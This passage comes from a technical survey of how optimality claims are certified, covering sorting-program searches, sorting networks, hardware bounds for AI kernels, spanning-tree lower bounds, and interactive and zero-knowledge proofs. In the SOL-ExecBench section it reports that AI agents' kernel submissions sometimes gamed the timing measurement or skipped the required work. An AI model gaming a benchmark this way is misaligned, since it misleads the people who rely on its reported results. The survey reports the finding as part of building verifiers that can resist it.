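These rules always leave at least one shortest program, so they are safe to use in a proof of optimality. Ullrich and Hack also use two shortcuts that lack this guarantee. The first considers only instructions that begin a shortest way of sorting some single ordering of the numbers. The second measures a program's progress by how many different arrangements of the numbers remain, and drops the program if it has more than k times the fewest remaining for any program one instruction shorter. For three numbers, there are 5,602 programs of the minimum length. All of them survive with k = 2, but only 222 survive with k = 1.

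With these shortcuts, the search found a 20-instruction program for four numbers in 2.4 seconds. For the lower bound, Ullrich and Hack removed the limit k and searched for a program with 19 instructions. The search ended after two weeks without finding one. This also rules out shorter programs, because adding useless instructions to one would produce a program with 19. Proving the lower bound took about 500,000 times as long as finding the 20-instruction program.

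Ullrich and Hack do not describe a certificate or a proof log, so a third party has to trust their program or rerun it for two weeks. Trusting it means relying on details that are easy to miss. For example, they call the two-week search exhaustive and say it ran without the limit k, but they don't say whether the other unsafe shortcut was off. With a certificate, a third party would not need to know such details.

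A satisfiability solver can supply the log for shortest resolution refutations. Ullrich and Hack tried several general-purpose solvers on the sorting problem, but none found a correct program for four numbers, even with a week of computing time and a terabyte of memory. Another possible certificate would resemble those for planning, with register states in place of situations, but the set of states could be enormous. Even with k = 1, the search for all 20-instruction programs examined 4.9 billion programs.

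### Which inputs a checker must test

Checking the witness also takes care. A theorem called the zero-one principle guarantees that a sorting network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list of numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues show that the principle fails for programs with conditional copies. They give a 26-instruction program, including loads and stores, that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. AlphaDev's correct program for four numbers has 28 instructions, so a verifier who tested only zeros and ones would have accepted a wrong program as an improvement.

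Ullrich and Hack test every ordering of different numbers and state that this is enough for all inputs. In their model it isn't always enough, because lists can contain equal numbers. The following program sorts any two different numbers in registers 1 and 2:

1. Compare register 1 with register 2.
2. If register 1 is less, copy it to the spare register.
3. If register 1 is greater, copy register 2 to the spare register.
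4. If register 1 is greater, copy it to register 2.
5. Copy the spare register to register 1.

If both numbers are 5, the conditional copies do nothing, and the last step replaces a 5 with whatever was in the spare register. A checker therefore also has to test lists with ties, which for four numbers means 75 patterns instead of 24.

The lower bound of 20 is still correct. Any program that sorts all lists also sorts the lists without ties, so if no 19-instruction program can sort the lists without ties, none can sort all lists. Testing too few inputs can only let an incorrect program pass as a witness. A correct 20-instruction witness does exist, because one 20-instruction program follows a standard sorting network, which handles ties correctly.

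### From one set of instructions to another

Ullrich and Hack conclude that they have confirmed AlphaDev's claim for three numbers, assuming both searches used the same instructions. The instruction sets differ slightly. AlphaDev's programs also contain conditional copies that act when the two compared values are equal. Ullrich and Hack leave these out because the order of equal numbers in a sorted list doesn't matter. However, two registers can hold equal values because one is a copy of the other, and the omitted instructions could then be useful.

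Memory and spare registers also matter. AlphaDev's 28-instruction program for sorting four numbers loads the first number twice, using memory as extra storage. It also uses six registers, while Ullrich and Hack's count of possible programs allows for five. The minimum of 20 therefore doesn't prove that 28 is the minimum for AlphaDev's kind of program.

The results for five numbers suggest that this matters. Ullrich and Hack put the minimum at about 33 instructions, without a proof. AlphaDev's program has 42 instructions, or 32 without its five loads and five stores. Either the additional storage saves an instruction, or Ullrich and Hack's search, which relied on the unsafe shortcuts, missed a shorter program.

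Larger changes to the instruction set have larger effects. Processors also have instructions that directly return the smaller or larger of two values. Ullrich and Hack found that using these reduces the minimum length from 11 instructions to 8 for three numbers and from 20 to 15 for four.

### Certificates for sorting networks

Sorting networks avoid these difficulties because they consist only of comparators and are measured by how many they contain, so additional processor instructions cannot invalidate the lower bound. However, the result is less informative about real programs. A comparator takes four instructions in Ullrich and Hack's model, so the smallest network for three numbers, with three comparators, becomes a program of 12 instructions, one more than the minimum.

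The minimum for eight inputs, 19 comparators, dates from the 1960s. According to *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, more than 40 years passed before Michael Codish and three colleagues proved in 2014 that nine inputs need 25 comparators. Their proof needed a large computer search, but the result for ten inputs then followed with hardly any further work from a theorem by David Van Voorhis. If s(n) is the minimum for n inputs, then

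s(n) ≥ s(n − 1) + ⌈log₂ n⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For ten inputs this gives 25 + 4 = 29, and a network with 29 comparators was already known.

| Inputs | Van Voorhis's lower bound | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 + 4 = 23 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 29 |
| 11 | 29 + 4 = 33 | 35 |
| 12 | 35 + 4 = 39 | 39 |

For eleven inputs, the theorem leaves a gap of two comparators, which Jannis Harder closed in 2020 with another search. Harder's method assigns to each set of lists the minimum number of comparators needed to sort every list in the set. By the zero-one principle, it is enough to consider lists of zeros and ones, so the full problem for eleven inputs is to find the minimum for the set of all 2¹¹ = 2,048 such lists.

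Some lower bounds for these sets are easy to prove. There are only n + 1 sorted lists of n zeros and ones, and without a comparator, different lists stay different. A set of more than n + 1 lists therefore needs at least one comparator. For two inputs, there are four lists and only three are sorted, so at least one comparator is necessary.

For larger bounds, the search considers every possible first comparator. Each one turns the set into another set, and the minimum for the original set is one more than the lowest minimum among the results. A set never needs fewer comparators than any of its subsets, and rearranging the positions in all the lists leaves the minimum unchanged, so one proved bound can serve for many other sets. This limits how many sets the search must handle. Harder also extended Van Voorhis's theorem to these sets, which ruled out large parts of the search.

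The certificate is a derivation of the bound of 35 for eleven inputs. Harder wrote a checker for it and proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the checker is correct. If the search program had a bug that skipped a case, the derivation would have a gap and the checker would reject it. Someone verifying the 19-instruction search has no such protection against skipped cases. The bound of 39 for twelve inputs follows from the bound of 35 by Van Voorhis's theorem, so it needs no further certificate.

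### Why the shortest program may not be the fastest

Engineers usually want a short program because they expect it to be fast. Mankowitz and colleagues tested this expectation on sorting programs. For programs without jumps, the correlation between length and running time was between 0.98 and 1.00. For programs that use jumps to sort up to five numbers, it was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. In a task from a programming competition, AlphaDev's 29-instruction program was faster than a 13-instruction program written by a human.

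Even without jumps, the shortest program isn't always the fastest. Neri wrote a program for sorting three numbers that has 18 instructions in machine code. AlphaDev's 17-instruction program took 6 to 29 per cent longer in tests on several machines. Ullrich and Hack ran all 5,602 of their minimum-length programs for this task on the same inputs, and the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds while the slowest took 10.9.

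The ranking also changes with how the routines are used. Ullrich and Hack built the small routines into two standard methods for sorting long lists. In quicksort, their best program was about 2 per cent faster than Neri's best. In mergesort, Neri's was faster, but by a margin too small to be meaningful. However many programs one measures, an untested one might be faster, so a claim that a program is the fastest needs a lower bound on running time.

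### A lower bound from the hardware

For some programs, the speed of the processor and its memory provides such a bound. The main examples are kernels, small programs that carry out one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers inside an AI model.

Suppose that every program for the task has to perform at least W arithmetic operations and move at least Q bytes between the memory and the processor. Suppose also that the processor can perform at most P operations per second and that the memory can transfer at most B bytes per second. Then the arithmetic takes at least W/P seconds and the transfers take at least Q/B seconds. The processor can calculate while data is moving, so we cannot add the two times, but the program has to wait for whichever takes longer. Its running time T therefore satisfies

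T ≥ max(W/P, Q/B).

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) apply this bound to a kernel that multiplies two matrices and adds a third. The kernel comes from the language model Jamba-Reasoning-3B and runs on an Nvidia B200, a graphics processor for AI.

1. The kernel has to move about 126 million bytes. The B200's memory transfers 8 trillion bytes per second, so this takes at least 0.016 milliseconds.
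2. The kernel performs about 427 operations per byte, or 54 billion in total. At the processor's maximum speed this takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 900 trillion operations per second.
3. The larger of the two times is 0.06 milliseconds, so this is the lower bound. Faster memory would not lower it.

If a generator's kernel takes 0.08 milliseconds, the optimality gap is 0.02 milliseconds. No other kernel can then save more than a quarter of the running time, provided that W, Q, P and B are right.

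W is the most doubtful of these numbers. Lin and colleagues get it by counting the operations in a given description of the task, but another method may need fewer, as the improvements on the school method for multiplying tables of numbers show. W is therefore not a lower bound for all programs. Lin and colleagues also point out that their analysis uses only the sizes of the tables. If a table contains many repeated values, a program may be able to skip some of the work.

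The calculation also involves an AI model. When the analysis software encounters an unfamiliar operation, a language model translates it into a standard mathematical form, and the software tests the translation by comparing results on examples. This is a reasonable way to produce estimates for hundreds of kernels, but it doesn't prove that the translations are correct. If a kernel runs faster than its supposed lower bound, Lin and colleagues check both the bound and the kernel for errors.

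The bound can also be too low to reach. A processor may slow down to limit its temperature or power consumption, for instance.

### How close AI-written kernels come

SOL-ExecBench contains 235 kernels taken from 124 AI models, and scores each submitted kernel by its distance from the hardware bound. Let T be its running time, T_min the lower bound and T_ref the running time of a reference program. The score is

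S = 1 / (1 + (T − T_min)/(T_ref − T_min)).

A kernel as slow as the reference scores 0.5, and one that reaches the lower bound scores 1. If the bound is 0.06 milliseconds and the reference takes 0.12, a kernel that takes 0.08 scores 0.75.

Lin and colleagues had AI agents write kernels for all the problems. The median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63 per cent of the gap between the reference and the bound. Few scores came close to 1, so for most of the kernels we don't know whether a much faster version exists.

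Researchers usually report progress as speedup over an existing program, which can be misleading. In Lin and colleagues' results, a kernel's speedup had almost no correlation with its distance from the bound. A kernel can be ten times as fast as the reference and still take more than ten times as long as the bound if the reference is very slow.

Lin and colleagues also rejected 14.5 per cent of the agents' submissions for gaming the measurement, either by appearing faster than they were or by not doing the required work. A running time has to be measured while the generator's own program is running, and the program may interfere with the measurement. The verifier doesn't have this problem with a route, because it can add up the length itself. When the generator is untrusted, even the upper bound on running time therefore needs protection from interference.

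In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 99 kernels for Arm processors, the kind used in most phones, and compared the results with expert-written kernels rather than with a hardware bound. On one generation of processors, the best agent's kernels were on average 2.74 times as fast as those in ncnn, a general-purpose library. They were only 0.70 times as fast as those in KleidiAI, a library hand-tuned by Arm's engineers, though they were faster on two of the six kernels. On newer processors with special instructions for tables of numbers, the agents fell much further behind the experts.

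An expert's kernel can disprove a claim of optimality by doing the same job faster, but it can't confirm one, since it may also be far from the fastest possible. The agents' kernels that beat ncnn by a wide margin might have seemed close to optimal if KleidiAI had not existed. KernelShift's scores therefore don't show how far the agents' or the experts' kernels are from the hardware bound.

### The cheapest way to connect a network

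Computer scientists often ask how a program's running time grows with the size of its input, ignoring constant factors. This question is less demanding than asking which program is the fastest, and some algorithms are provably optimal by this measure on every machine of the usual kind.

A recent example is the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect a set of towns at the lowest total cost, given the cost of building each possible cable between them. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which gives an algorithm whose running time is at most a constant times the number of possible cables. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three researchers credit the main ideas to an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra,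 and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

The lower bound has a short proof. Suppose an algorithm never reads the cost of some cable, and the towns would stay connected without that cable. The cable belongs in the answer if it is the cheapest of all, but not if it is the most expensive. The algorithm gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. In a network that stays connected whichever single cable is removed, the algorithm must therefore read all m costs, which takes at least m steps. No algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than linearly, so the new algorithm has the best possible growth rate.

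This proof covers all algorithms, including undiscovered ones, without searching through them. A verifier can check it in a minute. Unlike with routes and short programs, the upper bound is harder to check than the lower bound, because it requires proving that the algorithm is correct and fast on every network.

An earlier result shows that one can also prove an algorithm optimal without knowing how fast it is. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the same problem whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible, although how that time grew was unknown. The algorithm finds the best strategies for very small networks by brute force and uses them to solve large ones. Khanna, Putterman and Song proved that a linear number of comparisons between costs is enough to solve the problem, which implies that Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm runs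 in linear time.

Checking whether a proposed tree is a minimum spanning tree also takes linear time, using a method described in lecture notes from the University of Illinois. A verifier that receives a tree from a generator therefore saves at most a constant factor in time over computing one itself.

Constant factors still matter in practice, and the best one for this problem is unknown. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, counts only comparisons between costs. Each comparison involves two cables, so the argument about cables that the algorithm never looks at gives a lower bound of m/2 comparisons. Zadeh proves that for large m some networks need more than 1.641m comparisons, and that 5.824m are always enough. The previous explicit upper bound was 944m. The new upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 3.5.

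Surprisingly, some networks need more than m comparisons. The simplest argument for a lower bound counts the possible answers. Each comparison has two results, so an algorithm that makes at most k comparisons can end in at most 2ᵏ ways, and it needs at least one ending for each possible answer. Each answer is a subset of the m cables, and there are only 2ᵐ subsets, so this argument can never prove a bound above m.

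Zadeh overcomes this limit by also counting the information the algorithm must obtain to reach its answer. For example, suppose there are six towns with a possible cable between every pair, making 15 possible cables.

1. Divide the towns into two groups of three. There are ten ways to do this. Make the three cables within one group the cheapest, the three within the other group the next cheapest, and the nine between the groups the most expensive.
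2. The cheapest network leaves out the most expensive cable in each group and uses the cheapest of the nine between them. Even if the algorithm knows the groups, it needs two comparisons to find the right cable in each group and eight to find the cheapest of the nine, or twelve in total.
3. Each of these twelve comparisons could go either way, so for each division the algorithm must have at least 2¹² = 4,096 different endings.
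4. The answer reveals the division, because only one of its cables splits the towns into two groups of three. Different divisions therefore cannot share an ending, and the algorithm needs at least 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 endings.
5. Fifteen comparisons allow only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 endings, so the algorithm needs at least 16 comparisons for some costs.

For larger networks, Zadeh divides the towns repeatedly, and the same kind of counting gives the bound of 1.641m. A generator that claims an algorithm with the best possible growth rate can now prove it for this problem. If it claims the fewest possible comparisons, the best available proof does not rule out an algorithm that needs less than a third as many as Zadeh's.

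## Interactive and cryptographic proofs that nothing better exists

Most of the certificates so far are files that a checker reads from beginning to end. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, note that resolution proofs for hard problems can run to petabytes. If the verifier can ask the generator random questions, a short exchange can replace the file, though this introduces a small, known probability of error.

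### Counting the cheaper answers

Suppose a generator presents an answer with objective value c and claims that no valid answer has a lower value. We can write each possible answer as a string of n bits and define a logical formula F that is true exactly when the string describes a valid answer with a value below c. For the museum with five junctions in a ring, F would have one bit per junction, require a guard at one or both ends of every corridor, and allow at most two guards. The generator is then claiming that the number of strings that make F true is zero.

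To count these strings, we turn F into a polynomial P. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes a + b − ab. P equals 1 at every string that makes F true and 0 at every other string, so the sum of P over all 2ⁿ strings is the number of better answers.

Unlike a formula, a polynomial can be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 2, 3 or 57. These values have no logical meaning, but they make false statements easy to detect. If a generator falsifies one row in a table of a million rows, a random check will probably miss it. But two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points, so a false polynomial will almost always differ from the true one at a random point.

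Both parties calculate modulo a prime p, replacing each number with its remainder after division by p. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 with this arithmetic form a finite field. The prime should be larger than 2ⁿ, because otherwise the number of better answers could be a nonzero multiple of p, which would leave a remainder of zero. Such a prime needs only about n + 1 binary digits.

### The sum-check protocol

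The verifier still can't add up 2ⁿ terms. In 1992 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a protocol in which the generator adds them and the verifier checks the sum, one variable per round. Let d be the highest power of any single variable in P.

1. The generator leaves the first variable open, adds up P over all values 0 and 1 of the other variables, and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in one variable. The verifier checks that its degree is at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0, because this is the sum over all strings. The verifier then picks a random number r₁ from the field and sends it.
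2. The generator fixes the first variable at r₁, leaves the second open, adds up the rest and sends g₂. The verifier checks the degree and that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁), and picks a random r₂.
3. They continue until every variable has a value. The verifier then computes P(r₁, …, rₙ) directly from the formula and accepts if it equals gₙ(rₙ).

Take the four clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y, which resolution refuted in three steps, and let p = 101. The polynomial is

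P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + xy)(1 − x + xy)(1 − xy).

| Round | The generator sends | The verifier checks | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁(X) = 2X − 2X² | g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0 + 0 = 0 | r₁ = 3 |
| 2 | g₂(Y) = 36Y⁴ − 72Y³ + 17Y² + 19Y − 6 | g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −12 = g₁(3) | r₂ = 2 |
| End | Nothing | P(3, 2) = (−1) · 5 · 4 · (−5) = 100 = g₂(2) | None |

Modulo 101, −12 is the same number as 89, but the negative form is easier to follow.

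Without the last clause, the remaining three are all true only when x and y are both true, so the count is 1 and a generator that claims zero is wrong. The correct first polynomial would be 2X − X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The verifier would reject it as proof of a zero count, so the generator sends 2X − 2X² again, which passes. The two polynomials differ by X² and agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks r₁ = 3, the generator must justify the value −12, when the correct value is −3. This requires another false polynomial in round 2, and at the end the verifier computes the true value from the formula.

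A false claim can therefore succeed only if some random number is a point where the false polynomial agrees with the correct one. This has probability at most d/p in each round, so over n rounds the soundness error is at most nd/p. For the four clauses, n = 2, d = 4 and p = 101, so the bound is 8/101, about 8 per cent. Larger primes make the error negligible. With 100 variables, 1,000 clauses and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, it is less than one in 10²⁵, and the generator sends only about 100,000 numbers. Repeating the protocol independently reduces the error further, since a false claim would have to pass every time.

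### IP = PSPACE

The protocol works for every claim in coNP, so a short exchange between prover and verifier can establish a true lower bound even if the bound has no short certificate. This does not require NP = coNP, because the verifier accepts a small probability of error. A conventional certificate is the special case with a single message and no error.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that two classes of yes-or-no questions, IP and PSPACE, are equal. IP is the class of questions for which a generator can convince a randomized, polynomial-time verifier of every true "yes" by exchanging messages with it, while no generator has more than a tiny chance of passing off a "no" as a "yes". PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

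Because IP = PSPACE and PSPACE contains the polynomial hierarchy, an interactive proof can convince a verifier that a logical formula computes the required function and that no shorter formula does. The same holds for optimal plans in automated planning, even when a plan has exponentially many steps. This method doesn't work for shortest unrestricted programs, because PSPACE contains only decidable problems, and whether an unrestricted program is the shortest is undecidable in general.

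Questions in PSPACE can alternate many times between "for every" and "there is". The protocol turns "for every x" into the product of a polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and each such product can double the degree in the other variables. The protocol keeps the degree low by replacing x², x³ and all higher powers of x with x, which leaves the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1 unchanged. The verifier checks each replacement in an additional round.

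### What the conversation costs

In the sum-check protocol, the generator has to add up 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for the first polynomial alone. Even a generator that proved the lower bound in a second by clever search would still have to go through every string to convince the verifier. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, estimate that a generator testing 10 million strings a second could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes. No protocol for coNP can make the honest generator's work polynomial on every problem unless all problems in NP have fast randomized algorithms. The realistic aim is a protocol that adds little to the work the generator has already done in its search.

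The verifier also has to keep the generator from predicting its random numbers. In the example with three clauses, a generator that knew in advance that r₁ would be 0 could send the false polynomial and then answer every later question truthfully. A recording of the conversation proves nothing to anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

### Conversations that follow a solver's work

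Couillard and colleagues reduced the generator's work by using binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram evaluates a formula by testing one variable at a time, and its identical parts are merged, so it can be far smaller than a table of all the formula's values. If the part for "x is false" has the polynomial u and the part for "x is true" has the polynomial v, the whole diagram has the polynomial (1 − x)u + xv, so the generator can evaluate the polynomial at any point in one pass through the diagram. Some solvers already build these diagrams, and Couillard and colleagues showed that the intermediate stages of combining two diagrams provide the remaining polynomials needed for the interactive proof.

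The program blic solved 96 of 172 test formulas with alternating "for every" and "there is", compared with 98, 87 and 91 for three established solvers. Answering the verifier's questions took about 2.8 times as long as building the diagrams, and the error probability never exceeded about one in 800 million. On the largest version of a domino game, blic needed 25 seconds, the prover and verifier exchanged about 133 megabytes, and the verifier worked for one second. A solver that writes conventional proofs took about 80 minutes and produced a 7.5-gigabyte proof, which its checker took at least 85 minutes to read. Part of this difference arises because the conventional solver is written in Python and stores its proofs as text.

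Modern solvers decide logical satisfiability without decision diagrams. Czerner and colleagues came closer to those solvers with the Davis-Putnam procedure, a 1960s method that removes variables one at a time by performing all possible resolution steps on each. They translate clauses into polynomials using an unusual encoding: zero means true, AND becomes addition, OR becomes multiplication, x becomes 1 − x, and ¬x becomes x³. If no clause repeats x, the coefficient of x³ comes only from clauses with ¬x, and the coefficient of x only from clauses with x. The verifier can then imitate all the resolution steps on x by multiplying these two coefficients, even if there are too many clauses to read. In the four clauses above, removing x leaves y and ¬y, and removing y leaves one empty clause, so the final polynomial is the constant 1. Any nonzero value proves that the clauses are contradictory.

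The program icdp solved 79 of 108 test formulas within 20 minutes each. Checking all 79 results interactively took about a ten-thousandth of the time needed to check the corresponding conventional proofs. The gain is smaller against Kissat, a leading modern solver. The interactive verifier was still about ten times as fast as a standard checker reading Kissat's proofs, but Kissat found those proofs about 100,000 times as fast as icdp. That might be acceptable to a verifier who cares only about their own time, but not to someone who has to run the prover too. The interactive method also can't be used on formulas that only Kissat can solve.

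*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction to Davis-Putnam, so its system, ResCertify, accepts any resolution proof. It needs a second generator that can't communicate with the first. ResCertify finished all but 16 of 2,890 formulas within an hour. For the larger ones, the verifier was about 1,000 times as fast as a conventional checker for resolution proofs, and the generator's part of the protocol took about 150 times as long as finding the proof.

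This implementation leaves out one of the protocol's two tests. The verifier checks that the proof is correct but assumes that the generator's data have the form of a resolution proof. Czerner and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the solver's source code is public, but it is less reasonable when the generator is an AI system whose developer publishes no code. The implementation also cannot yet handle DRAT, the proof format that most modern solvers write.

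All three systems can certify a lower bound once someone translates "valid and cheaper than c" into their language. The published tests don't measure how much overhead that translation adds on optimization problems.

### Succinct proofs and what they assume

With a succinct proof, the generator sends the verifier one short string instead of exchanging messages with it, and the verifier checks the string in far less time than it would take to read the certificate. In a common construction, the generator first commits to its certificate with a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. It then runs both sides of an interactive protocol, computing the verifier's random numbers by applying a hash function to the messages so far. These numbers look random, and changing a message changes the numbers that follow, so the generator can't choose them freely.

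The generator can, however, try many messages until one happens to let a false claim pass. The sum-check protocol protects the verifier against generators of unlimited power, while a succinct proof is sound only if the generator lacks the computing time or mathematical insight to break the cryptography. Some constructions also depend on a setup in which somebody creates secret numbers and must then delete them, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs.

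A succinct proof shortens what the verifier reads, but the generator's work still grows with the length of the certificate, so exponentially long certificates remain infeasible.

Linear programs suit this approach because their certificates are small. Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, in *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs*, present Otti, a compiler from 2022 that turns an optimization problem into equations over a finite field, ready for a succinct proof. A simplified version of one of their examples is to minimize 14a + 2b, where a and b are at least zero, subject to a + b ≥ 3 and 2a − b ≥ 4. The generator has to show three things:

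- The answer a = 7/3, b = 2/3 meets both requirements.
- The multipliers 6 and 4 are valid, because 6(a + b) + 4(2a − b) = 14a + 2b.
- The two values match. The answer costs 14 · 7/3 + 2 · 2/3 = 34, and the multipliers prove a lower bound of 6 · 3 + 4 · 4 = 34.

Otti's equations express only these checks. The solver that found the numbers doesn't appear in them.

Otti represents fractions with 32 binary digits after the point, so it can't represent 7/3 exactly. It therefore compares values up to a small tolerance, and an accepted proof shows only that the answer is very nearly optimal.

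The largest linear program tested had 2,750 variables and became about 3.6 million equations. Every proof for a linear program was at most 81 kilobytes and took less than a second to verify. Producing the proof took on average 40 times as long as solving the problem without one.

Otti also covers training simple classifiers, where a condition has to hold at every data point. For one data set the proof software ran out of memory, so Angel and colleagues had it check only a random half of the points. If a generator's result fails at a single point, this check misses the failure half the time, and stronger cryptography would not change that. The researchers expect such a result to still be close to optimal, but have not worked out how close.

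### A correct run and an optimal result

Angel and colleagues first considered proving that the solver had run correctly. With an existing compiler, even a linear program with three variables and three equations required over a million multiplications, because the compiler's equations had to represent every loop and memory access the solver might perform. Proving that the result is optimal took less computation and was closer to what the user wants to know.

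A cryptographic proof that an optimization program ran correctly need not show that its answers are optimal. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026) runs NSGA-II, a well-known optimization method, inside software that produces a cryptographic proof of a program's execution. NSGA-II improves a population of candidate answers by recombining and mutating them, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers it reports are the best. The proof shows only that those answers came from this program and these inputs.

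A proof of the run would be more useful for an exhaustive search. Ullrich and Hack's two-week search for a 19-instruction sorting program left third parties unsure whether one of its unsafe shortcuts was on. A proof of the run would identify the exact search program that ran, so anyone could check. If the shortcut was off, the lower bound would follow. But Angel and colleagues report that earlier proof systems slowed computations at least a thousandfold, and at that rate the two-week search would take 38 years.

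It is usually better to give a succinct proof that a sound checker accepted some proof log for the bound c. This proof would establish optimality without anyone sending the log.

### Proofs that hide the certificate

A generator's operator may want to keep a certificate secret, because a proof log can reveal how a commercial solver searches and the problem itself may contain confidential data. Angel and colleagues give the example of a school that commits to secret admission criteria and later proves to applicants that its choices were optimal under them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

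In 2022, Ning Luo and colleagues introduced such a system for logical formulas, called ZKUNSAT. It turns each clause of a resolution proof into a polynomial whose roots represent the clause's entries. The generator commits to these polynomials and uses equations between them to show that each clause follows from earlier ones. The verifier learns the number of steps and the size of the largest clause. ZKUNSAT hides the proof itself, but the verifier's work still grows with the proof's length.

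Memory was the main limit on ZKUNSAT. In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) tested it on 510 proofs from a 2002 solver competition, and it exhausted 32 gigabytes of memory on 290 of them. Solvers often combine many resolution steps into one line, and ZKUNSAT had to store every intermediate clause. The paper's method processes the steps in chains of a fixed length, such as 16, and pads shorter chains to hide their true length. It certified about 62 per cent more formulas than ZKUNSAT.

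In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), the generator hides multipliers instead. To show that a system of linear inequalities has no solution, it proves that it has multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction.

If part of the problem is hidden, a dishonest generator can put a contradiction there, making the claim that no better answer exists true but meaningless. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) addresses the same danger in comparing a secret circuit with a public specification, and requires a separate proof that the hidden formula can be satisfied. For an optimality claim, the witness already provides this proof, because contradictory requirements would have no valid answer. This works as long as the generator proves that the witness is valid and that the lower bound holds for the same committed data.

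### AI outputs that carry proofs

Two proposals from 2026 would attach proofs to the outputs of AI systems in general. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an AI agent prove that an action satisfies a formal policy before anyone accepts the action. The policy is translated into a polynomial that is zero when the policy holds and positive otherwise. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its sides, AND becomes addition, and OR becomes multiplication. A succinct proof then shows that the polynomial's value is zero.

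In this scheme, a computation is a table in which each column points to the column it depends on. To show that 2² = 4, the table has columns for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, and each of the last two points to the one before it. A proof log has the same structure, since each line follows from earlier ones, so the scheme could in principle carry a certificate of optimality. But the scheme couldn't simply express the claim that no cheaper answer exists, because "for all" ranges over the columns of a table, and a table of all possible n-bit answers would have 2ⁿ columns.

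*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes "proof-carrying output". A public authority publishes a precise condition on inputs and outputs, and the AI system returns its answer with a proof that the condition holds, written for example in the proof assistant Rocq. The user checks the proof with an independent program. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the answer, the proof, the condition, the time and the version of the checking program in a ledger that nobody can alter. The proof stays private until an audit. The record establishes who relied on what, which a succinct proof alone would not.

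Avni and colleagues demonstrate the idea on tax computation, self-driving cars and recommendations. Their conditions can use "for all" only over a bounded range. This is enough to express that no better answer up to a given size exists, but the AI system would still have to find a proof. Most conditions of this kind are weaker. For example, a proof that a tax bill follows the published rules shows that the amount is correct for the deductions the taxpayer claimed, but it doesn't rule out a lower bill with another permitted set of deductions.

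## Trusting the checker and the statement it checks

A verifier who accepts a certificate no longer has to trust the generator, but still has to trust the checker and the statement that the checker tested. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted claim to be true. For the log proving that the museum with five junctions needs three guards, it includes:

- The rules: they must derive only true inequalities from true ones.
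- The checker's version of the rules: a checker that divided an inequality by 2 and forgot to round up the coefficients would accept false bounds.
- The parser, which reads the problem from a file: if it misreads a corridor, the checker proves a bound for a different museum.
- The compiler, which turns the checker's source code into machine instructions, and the computer that runs them.
- The output: a program can reach the right verdict and print the wrong one.
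- The formal statement: the five inequalities and the sum to be minimized must describe the real museum and what it wants to save.

The solver and its log are not part of the trusted base, because a mistake in them can at worst make the checker reject a true claim.

For lower bounds, the underlying logic only has to be consistent and able to confirm finite calculations. Suppose such a logic proved that no round trip is shorter than 18 km, although a 17 km trip exists. Adding up the roads of that trip would give a proof in the same logic that the trip is 17 km long, so the logic would be inconsistent. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes the same point about proofs that a program is safe, which are also proofs that no counterexample exists. Most known failures come from the other parts of the trusted base.

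### Proofs with hints

A checker that does less work is easier to get right, and hints relieve it of searching. LRAT is a proof format for showing that a set of clauses is contradictory. It numbers the clauses, and each new clause comes with a list of the earlier ones that justify it, in the order in which the checker needs them. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates this with the four clauses that resolution refuted in three steps: (1) x ∨ y, (2) x ∨ ¬y, (3) ¬x ∨ y and (4) ¬x ∨ ¬y. An LRAT proof has two steps:

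1. Add clause 5, which is just x, with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true.
2. Add the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 is then false.

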